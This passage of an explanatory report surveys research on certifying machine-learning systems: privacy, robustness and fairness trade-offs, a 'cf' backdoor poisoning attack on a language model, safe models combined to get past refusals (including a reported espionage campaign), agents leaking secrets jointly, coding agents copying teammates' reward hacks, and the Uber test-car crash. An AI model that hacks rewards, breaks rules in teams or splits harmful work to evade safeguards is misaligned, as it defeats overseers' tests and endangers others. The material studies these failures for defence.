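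Song and colleagues also retrained each kind of model six times, leaving out ten different training pictures each time. The robust model's confidence in the missing pictures changed more than the ordinary model's did, so its behaviour depended more on individual pictures. The leak also grew with the amount of adversarial training. The best attack was right 67.2 per cent of the time when the researchers altered half of the training pictures, and 72.2 per cent when they altered three quarters. This rise is good evidence that adversarial training itself caused the leak.

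Defences did not increase the leak in every test. Song and colleagues tested six, three of which use mathematical proofs during training to limit the worst effect an alteration can have. All six increased the leak on a set of face photographs, but on pictures of clothing the three proof-based defences leaked less than ordinary training. The models trained with those three fitted the clothing data poorly, so they contained less information that could leak. They classified only 74 to 86 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary model.

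### Private training and small groups

Training with differential privacy limits membership inference but usually lowers accuracy, and the loss can fall mainly on small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models on images of handwritten digits, with only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97 per cent of 8s and 99 per cent of 2s. A model trained privately with DP-SGD, at an ε of 6.23, recognised 77 per cent of 8s and 98 per cent of 2s.

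A batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s. Because the model was bad at 8s, each one required a large change to the model, but DP-SGD's cap on each record's effect removed most of that change. The added noise could then obscure the little that remained. With only the cap or only the noise, the model still recognised 93 per cent of 8s, so the damage came mostly from combining them. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased the privacy loss.

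Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects for tweets in African-American English and for darker-skinned faces in a dataset of 500 darker-skinned and 29,500 lighter-skinned faces.

Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy under private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, although the ordinary model was less accurate for women. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces the unequal effects to how strong each group's distinguishing features are, how severely the cap cuts its contributions, and how many records it has. An auditor who knows only a group's size therefore can't predict how much accuracy it will lose.

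### Fairness constraints and the people they protect

Improving fairness can also weaken privacy, particularly for the people the fairness constraint is meant to help. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) studied equalised odds, a form of group fairness that requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Chang and Shokri generated 2,500 artificial records in two groups and trained on half of them. The smaller group had only about 50 records whose correct answer was "no", so only about 25 were in the training data. An ordinary model correctly classified 41.6 per cent of the "no" records in the smaller group, compared with 84.6 per cent of those in the larger group. They then trained models under a constraint that made the groups' error rates almost identical on the training data.

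| | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in error rates, training data | 37.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Largest gap in error rates, new data | 43.0 points | 27.5 points |
| Membership attack on the disadvantaged subgroup | 61.8% | 69.2% |

The model met the fairness constraint largely by memorising. It became much more accurate on the few training records from the disadvantaged subgroup, but most of the unfairness remained for new people. Adversarial training produced the same pattern. The model had the desired property far more often on its training data than on other data, and this difference helped the attacker.

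For the other three subgroups, the attack's accuracy changed by less than one point. Because the disadvantaged subgroup made up only 2 per cent of the records, a privacy test that averaged over all records would have shown an attack accuracy of about 53 per cent both before and after. Yet for one record, the attacker's success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent.

These experiments used small models and artificial data, although Chang and Shokri also used real datasets. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) confirms that minority subgroups leak more across the datasets it covers, but finds that some fairness methods lower the risk for particular subgroups while others shift it unevenly between them.

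### Exact fairness and strict privacy

Differential privacy would limit every person's risk from membership inference, so a developer may want to guarantee it together with fairness. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) proved that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal rates of false positives or false negatives across groups, even for a developer who knows the full statistics of the population.

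*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) explains what goes wrong. A method that must always be both private and fair may be able to produce only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. The basic argument is short for the strict form of differential privacy, in which δ is zero. Suppose a training method M can produce the model h from a dataset D, and that another dataset D′ differs from D in k records. Changing one record can shrink the probability of h by a factor of at most e^ε, so

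> Pr[M(D′) = h] ≥ e^(−kε) × Pr[M(D) = h] > 0

If M can produce a model h from one dataset, it can therefore produce h from every other dataset of the same size. If M must never produce an unfair model, h has to be fair on all of those datasets. But if h accepts some people and rejects others, there is a dataset in which it accepts every qualified member of one group and rejects every qualified member of another. M can therefore only produce models that accept everyone or reject everyone.

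Allowing a small gap in error rates does not help, because the gap in that dataset is 100 percentage points. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* therefore proves a stronger theorem, which rules out useful accuracy even if the model guarantees only approximate fairness.

Tolerating rare failures does help. Cummings and colleagues showed that a method can be differentially private and, with high probability, approximately fair, and they gave an efficient algorithm that keeps its accuracy. *How unfair is private learning?* also argues that both impossibility theorems cover only the strict form of differential privacy (δ = 0), which developers rarely use. DP-SGD, for example, has a δ above zero. The theorems do rule out a certificate that promises both strict differential privacy and fairness without exception, but a vendor has little reason to promise that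 much.

### A grid of defences and risks

Conflicts like these led Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) to arrange published findings in a grid of seven defences and eight risks. Their paper's title, *SoK*, stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security. The table shows how five of the defences affect four of the risks.

| Defence | Mistakes on altered inputs | Leaks about who was in the training data | Leaks about hidden traits, such as race | Unequal treatment of groups |
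|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer (the aim) | More | Not studied | More |
| Private training | More, with exceptions | Fewer (the aim) | Fewer | More |
| Fairness constraints | More | More | Fewer, with exceptions | Less (the aim) |
| Removing unusual records | Fewer | More | More | More |
| Explaining each decision | More | More | More | Disputed |

Improving one property can also strengthen another. A fairness constraint makes a model's outputs more alike across groups, which makes it harder for an attacker to infer someone's race from them. There is a proof of this for one common fairness measure, but an attacker who knows the exact fairness method and its settings may still succeed. Removing unusual records from the training data defends against planted data and also helps engineers catch altered inputs. However, those records may belong to a minority, and a model retrained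 without them memorises other records instead.

Using differential privacy to certify a model's robustness can make its training data less private. Duddu and colleagues note that engineers can certify robustness by applying differential privacy to the pixels of an image, so that no small alteration changes the output much. Song and colleagues tested a method of this kind and found that it made membership inference easier. The guarantee in this method covers the pixels of one image, whereas a privacy certificate must cover the people in the training data.

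Duddu and colleagues conjecture that most of these interactions come from overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation of a single record is the probability that the model classifies it correctly when it is in the training data, minus that probability when it is not.

They also list factors that affect one or both of these, such as the size of the model and how differently it behaves on training records and new ones. If a defence increases a factor and a risk grows with that factor, they predict that the defence will increase the risk. Adversarial training makes a model's behaviour on training records more distinctive, which membership attacks exploit, so they predict that it will increase the risk of these attacks. This matches what Song and colleagues measured.

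Fourteen of the grid's 56 cells had no published evidence. Duddu and colleagues tested their predictions for two of these cells on census data. They chose those two partly because they already had the necessary software.

Researchers predicted that fairness constraints would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, but that this benefit would vanish for records with many details. With ten details per person, the constraints raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowered the model's accuracy from 84 to 78 per cent. With 20 or 30 details, the reconstruction error was practically the same for the fair and ordinary models.

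The other prediction was that explanations of individual decisions would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker used the explanations to try to tell whether women made up 50 or 10 per cent of it. With one explanation method, the attacker was right 81 per cent of the time when the model used 15 details per person, but did no better than guessing (50 per cent) when it used 35. Larger models also revealed more, as predicted.

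The reconstruction result is more convincing because it compares a model with and without the defence. The other experiment compares explanations only with blind guessing. An attacker who saw just the model's ordinary outputs might have done as well, and then releasing explanations would add no risk. Duddu and colleagues say that their method finds correlations, not causes, and needs expert judgment when factors point in opposite directions. The method also agrees with most earlier findings, but that is weak support because they drew the factors from much of the same literature. The grid seems most useful as a list of what to test.

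### Measuring the effects directly

Two of the survey's authors later helped build software for such tests. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes this software, a library of attacks, defences and measurements that covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. An engineer can use it to apply one defence to a model and then measure the effect on an unrelated risk.

The first results are mixed. Adversarial training changed the leakage of race and sex by only about two percentage points on census data, and gave inconsistent results on photographs of faces. Its effect on theft, in which someone trains a copy of a model from its answers, also varied. On the face data, stronger adversarial training raised the agreement between original and copy from 88 to nearly 100 per cent, but the original model's accuracy fell from 81 to 66 per cent. Removing unusual records had no meaningful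 effect on theft.

Waheed and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model they trained to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. An attacker had added the meaningless word "cf" to some of the 67,349 training sentences and given those sentences a label of the attacker's choice. If this backdoor attack works, the model gives that label to any sentence containing "cf". The researchers then measured whether private training, which has a different purpose, would stop the attack.

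| Planted sentences | Attack success, ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely stopped the attack with 67 planted sentences but had almost no effect against 3,367, so a tester who tried only one of these numbers would have judged it either excellent or useless. A filter designed to stop such attacks, which deletes words that look out of place, held the attack to about 8 per cent at every scale from 6 sentences to 3,367.

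Waheed and colleagues relate the pattern to group privacy, the rule that a guarantee weakens from ε to kε when k records change together. The rule fits the direction of the results, but not the amount of protection. For 67 records and an ε of 1, it allows a probability to change by a factor of e^67, which is too large to rule anything out. The protection at 67 sentences was real, but the privacy certificate did not cover it, so a vendor who wanted to advertise it would need a separate test.

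The library cannot yet apply adversarial training and DP-SGD to the same model, because both change the training step. It can therefore measure how one defence affects another property, but not whether a model with both defences has both properties.

### What a trade-off leaves possible

A trade-off shows that one change made another property worse, but some model may still satisfy both requirements. Song and colleagues' experiments with clothing pictures provide a simple test. Suppose a buyer wants a model that is at least 75 per cent accurate on altered pictures and limits a membership attack to being right at most 55 per cent of the time. For the model in the last row of the table, the researchers added a penalty during adversarial training that makes the model respond similarly to a picture and its altered version.

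| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on altered new pictures | Best membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

Only the last model meets both requirements. It is better than the ordinary model on both, but it loses about five points of ordinary accuracy. On the face photographs, the same penalty reduced the leak from 68.8 to 63.1 per cent, still above the ordinary model's 55.9 per cent. Song and colleagues leave open whether future defences will avoid the conflict altogether.

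Researchers have made similar progress in combining private training with fairness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that showing a model more examples from small groups would invalidate the privacy calculation for DP-SGD. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) presents a version of DP-SGD that samples groups unevenly and reduces the accuracy gap between them at the same ε. On photographs of celebrities, it lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points.

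Being able to achieve each pair of properties does not guarantee being able to achieve all of them together. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* presents two methods that guarantee both differential privacy and equalised odds, but identifies trade-offs that appear only when a developer requires fairness, privacy and accuracy together. The simpler method also requires data on each person's group when making a decision, which could itself count as unequal treatment.

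None of this makes joint certification impossible in general, but a vendor has to check every certificate against the final model. Some proofs will carry over. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds however a record's effect on the model is calculated, as long as the calculation uses only that record and the current model, and the cap and noise come afterwards. Engineers can therefore add adversarial training of this kind and keep the same ε, if the noise and the number of steps don't change. A constraint on groups' error rates requires a new privacy calculation, because one person's record then affects how training treats everyone else's, much as it did in deduplication.

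Test results are less durable than such proofs. After adding noise for privacy or a constraint for fairness, the hiring assistant's vendor would have to repeat the accuracy, fairness and membership tests and report results for small groups separately. If the model fails one test and the engineers retrain it, they have to run the others again too.

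## AI models and agents that pass tests alone and fail together

Repeating every test on the final version of a model shows only how that model behaves by itself. Many products now combine several models, often as agents, which are language models that use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tests of single agents can mislead about a group even if nobody alters any of them. The group may be able to do something no member can do alone, or reveal something no member reveals alone, and the members may behave differently once they see each other's work.

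### Two harmless abilities that make a harmful one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) contains about the smallest possible example of safe parts combining into an unsafe system. The paper describes an AI system by its capabilities, meaning anything the system can do or obtain, and by rules for which capabilities together produce a new one. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

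Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

> cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
>
> cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
>
> cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

In a hospital, u₁ might be the ability to read patients' records, u₂ the ability to email outside addresses, and f the ability to send patients' records to outsiders. An auditor could correctly certify that an agent with only u₁ is safe and that an agent with only u₂ is safe, but a system that contains both agents and lets them pass information to each other is unsafe.

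The failure depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, anything the combined system reached would follow from a single starting capability, so the agent with that capability could have reached it alone. Certificates for the separate agents would then cover the combined system. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public collections, and found such joint requirements in 42.6 per cent (47.4 per cent of one collection and 36.5 per cent of the other).

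That figure is a poor measure of danger, because most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary. It also relies partly on an automatic rule for identifying the requirements. Two people checked a tenth of the records, and a replication on two further collections was still pending.

Spera acknowledges that the failure of safe sets to combine is "not a new mathematical observation" and cites older work in logic and computer security. The example is correct, but some of the paper's other theorems are not. One of them states that capabilities have diminishing returns (submodularity), which implies that two capabilities together never add more to the closure than the sum of what each adds alone. In the three-capability example, starting from nothing, u₁ adds one item, u₂ adds one, and the two together add three, although the theorem allows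 at most two. The paper's guarantee for a method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, so that guarantee fails too.

The paper's own algorithm can quickly check whether a given set is a *minimal* unsafe set, one that becomes safe if any member is removed. It computes the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. This conflicts with another of the paper's theorems, which classes the problem as computationally hard. Only the non-composition result is worth relying on here.

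### How often safe parts make an unsafe agent

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured actual failures in an agent that updates its own memory, instructions and tools as it gains experience. In one of their illustrations, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts on file, and an update to the memory puts a bank account on file. Bob gets access to the account only if the agent keeps both updates.

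With no attacker involved, the researchers ran the agent with neither update in a pair, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and if each update alone left it able to do its job. They tested sets of three the same way, counting a set only if every smaller combination was safe.

| Test collection | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
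|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates differ about tenfold, largely because the collections contain different tasks, so there is no general danger rate. All the results also come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. The last column is more troubling for certification, because a tester who checked every update alone and then every pair would have approved all 18 of its systems.

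Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of part and n versions of each, there are 3n² pairs and n³ sets of three, which makes 1,300 combinations when n is 10 and just over a million when n is 100. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that keeps a map of risky combinations and checks one only when the agent is about to act on it, much like the run-time monitor in the taxiing case. It checked 20 to 34 per cent of the candidate actions and cut the failure rate to at most 1.27 per cent.

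### Models from different developers

An attacker can combine models from developers who know nothing of each other. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests whether this makes misuse easier. The paper assumes an attacker with two models, a highly capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them but lacks the skill to carry them out. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a job to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

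One such pair succeeded on about 43 per cent of 300 harmful programming tasks, while neither model alone succeeded on much more than 3 per cent. When the researchers split the tasks but gave all the pieces to the same model, the success rate barely improved, so the gain came from combining the models.

This was the largest increase they found. Another weak model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks alone and about half with help, so it is hard to call that model safe even by itself. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the rates are approximate. The models are also long out of date, though success generally rose when either model in the pair was more capable. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a hacking group has since used the method outside the laboratory, getting past a developer's safeguards by dividing an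 espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents.

The strong model in these experiments refused the requests it should have refused and helped with ordinary programming, so its safety certificate was accurate. Making it refuse more reliably would not have changed the result. Such a certificate can also go out of date without any change to the certified model, because another developer may release a model that works better in combination with it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

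### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

Facts combine in much the same way as abilities. Alice's employer learned her diagnosis by comparing two anonymised hospital tables, and an attacker can do something similar by questioning several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a company with three agents. One has the name that goes with each customer number, another has a record of what each customer number bought, and the third has information about insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart, although none of the agents held that information.

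The researchers invented 119 scenarios of this kind. In each, the facts held by separate agents could be combined to reach either a sensitive conclusion or a harmless one. The researchers gave the attacker, itself a language model, a correct plan of what to ask. The results therefore show how much leaks to an attacker with such a plan, and one that had to work out the plan would probably do worse.

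They tested two main defences. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what they could infer from one more answer. In the second, the agents share their records of past questions and vote on each new one, and a single vote against blocks the answer. The researchers also tried having one agent vote several times. Each cell in the table gives the share of secrets that leaked, followed by the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

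| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 69%, 69% | 66%, 66% | 30%, 64% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows | 11%, 57% | 3%, 53% | 6%, 62% |
| Shared records and a vote | 14%, 70% | 10%, 70% | 12%, 66% |
| One agent voting several times | 3%, 57% | 7%, 61% | 19%, 66% |

In the first row, Qwen and Gemini gave away secrets exactly as often as they completed harmless tasks. They seem to have been unable to tell which questions were dangerous, since each saw only its own small, innocent piece. Both defences cut the leaks sharply. For Qwen and Gemini, voting on shared records did not make the agents less useful, while the theory-of-mind defence blocked more harmless work. With so few scenarios, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

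The researchers also gave the defended agents a list of the combinations that count as sensitive and a record of earlier questions, neither of which the agents in the first row had. That information alone cut GPT-5's leaks from 30 to 8 per cent, but Qwen leaked as much as before. A real company would have to write such a list itself, and the dangerous combinations are presumably the ones that nobody has thought of. Even with the best pairing of model and defence, the agents both protected the secret and completed the matching harmless task in only 62 per cent of scenarios.

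Differential privacy would limit what the answers reveal together, but it adds noise, and a billing department can't use an agent that sometimes names the wrong customer. A more practical option may be information-flow control, which labels each piece of data, carries the labels along whenever data are combined, and restricts where labelled data may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, found that this was the only kind of mechanism to cover both leaks from combined answers and leaks that build up over a session. The survey also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its sources of data under a single privacy policy.

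### Agents that cheat after seeing a teammate cheat

In the examples so far, each agent in the group behaves much as it did when tested alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents can also change their behaviour when they see what others have done. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid studied it in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

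Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that followed these rules either handed in a correct program and accepted one failed test, or pointed out that the test was wrong. Agents that cheated wrote code to make the faulty test pass.

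Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent of those that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

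These numbers alone do not show that seeing the cheat caused the difference. Some problems may tempt agents to cheat more than others, and an agent working on one of those is more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted files, changing one feature at a time. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

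| What the agent was shown | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty file | 6% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The second row explains the first round. Team members had read that sentence and lone agents had not, and it was enough to produce cheating even without teammates. Comparing 7 per cent with 94 therefore exaggerates the effect of having teammates. For this model, the fairer comparison is between 44 per cent when no accepted cheat was visible and 96 per cent when one was. The gap was wider for GPT-4.1, which went from 9 to 86 per cent.

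Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. The label experiments support the first explanation, since the code was identical and only the verdict on it changed. But many agents also copied cheats that the file marked as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission. Both are probably at work. Even a reviewer who catches nearly every cheat does not stop the spread if the rejected code stays where other agents can read it.

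Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, mainly when they came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat already in the file was unlabelled, but 82 per cent cheated if it was marked as accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The cheating carried over to new work, though not very far. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

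Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

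These experiments are strong but narrow. Every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, so the temptation to cheat was about as strong as it could be. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A model's good result in one of these set-ups is weak evidence about another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with other kinds of cheat and found nearly the opposite ranking of developers. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats in up to 85 per cent of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied almost none. The two studies tested different model versions, so their results don't contradict each other.

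### Other things that change in a group

Like cheating, breaking ethical rules can depend on whether agents work alone or together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks for a fictional consultancy and software firm. The teams met more of the business goals but followed the ethical rules less well. Agents with a narrow piece of the work tended to overlook rules that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

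Agents that are competent alone can also perform worse in a group. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of most models often failed to put together the facts they were supposed to share, and chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, which is worse than chance. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85 per cent.

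In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents compete for scarce resources, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. Every request was within a single agent's ability. With the shared budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while one agent serving everybody achieved 64 per cent. Some failures were easy to repair. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the same model's success rate from about 71 to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's rate without them.

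### What a better test of one agent could catch

The cheating is the easiest of these failures to find by testing a single agent, because Vaid largely found it that way. In most of the experiments, the "team" was a file that Vaid had prepared. A tester could show one agent an empty file, an accepted cheat and a rejected cheat, and report how often it cheats in each case. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

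Anderson objects that such tests can't show how a whole group will develop. That is true of the details, but single-agent results can give some idea of whether cheating will grow or die out. Hu and colleagues analyse this using two rates that a tester can measure on one agent. Suppose each agent reads k submissions that passed the automatic check, and a small share x of all such submissions are cheats. Roughly kx of the agents will then see one cheat. If an agent that sees one copies it with probability θ, and agents that see none pass honestly with probability u, the share of cheats among the next set of passing submissions is about

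> x × kθ / u

Cheating therefore grows at first if kθ is greater than u. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, kθ is 0.5, so cheating shrinks on easy tasks where 80 per cent of honest attempts pass (u = 0.8) but grows by about two thirds each time on hard tasks where only 30 per cent pass (u = 0.3). An agent that copies a cheat one time in ten might look acceptable in a test and still spread cheating through a team with difficult work. The experiments fit this pattern. Over the full range of tasks, honest solutions diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks the cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left.

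Testing one agent alone can only partly show whether a system prevents joint disclosure. A tester can give the agent a list of sensitive combinations and the full history of what the other agents have revealed, then see whether it refuses the question that would complete the secret. GPT-5 would do fairly well on this test and Qwen badly. But the result holds only if the deployed system supplies that list and history. If the agents keep separate records, the certificate rests on an assumption that nobody has shown to be true, as the encryption proof for Wi-Fi did.

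Testing the strong model alone would not have exposed the misuse that Jones and colleagues describe, because nothing in its behaviour was wrong. The tester has to measure how much the strong model's harmless help improves the results of other models an attacker could obtain, and repeat the measurement as new models appear. But the developer of a closed system, like the agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, knows all the parts and can test the assembled system or monitor it in use.

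Anderson found in August 2026 that the safety reports released with new models contained almost no evaluations of agents in groups. A certificate for a single agent would be more useful if it stated which tools, records and other agents were present during the test. Some researchers want to go further and write such conditions into contracts between agents. Contracts could help when the owners of a system's parts cooperate, but they would not stop an attacker from combining two companies' models without telling either company.

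## The 2018 Uber test-car death: safety functions that did not work as one system

A company that builds a closed system can test its parts together, but sometimes two of the parts interfere with each other. Uber's self-driving division fitted its driving system to Volvos that already had automatic emergency braking. Both companies thought the two systems could not run at the same time, so the Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

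The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

It was just before 10 p.m., and the road was dry and lit. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber's system tracked objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions.

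| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
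| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |

The system's prediction step relied on steady labels, which its labelling step did not provide. The system detected the woman in time but never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not tell that she was moving, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the system assumed she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

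The next problem was braking. Uber had limited how hard its system could brake and how quickly the braking force could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the system held back the brakes for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator got no warning when this pause began. After the pause, the system braked as hard as it was allowed to if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

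Uber introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Without the pause, the outcome would probably have been the same, because the system recognised the danger too late for braking within Uber's limits to slow the car much. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

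The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

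Uber's design depended on an attentive operator, but the company did little to make sure operators paid attention. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had evidence that operators were not always attentive. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable.

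### Why the Volvo's own braking was off

The Volvo XC90 came with a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. It worked normally when a person drove the car. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make this system switch off whenever Uber's system took over. The two companies gave two reasons:

- Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals.
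- The car's brake module had no rule for which system to obey if both sent it a braking command.

Both reasons are sensible, and keeping both systems on without solving these problems could have been dangerous. But Uber's system did not replace every Volvo function it switched off. It could not brake to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, as the Volvo could.

After the crash, Volvo ran 20 simulations of what its own system would have done, varying the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

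The simulation favoured Volvo's system by assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track when it drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

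Uber and Volvo later solved both problems. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

### What anyone had certified

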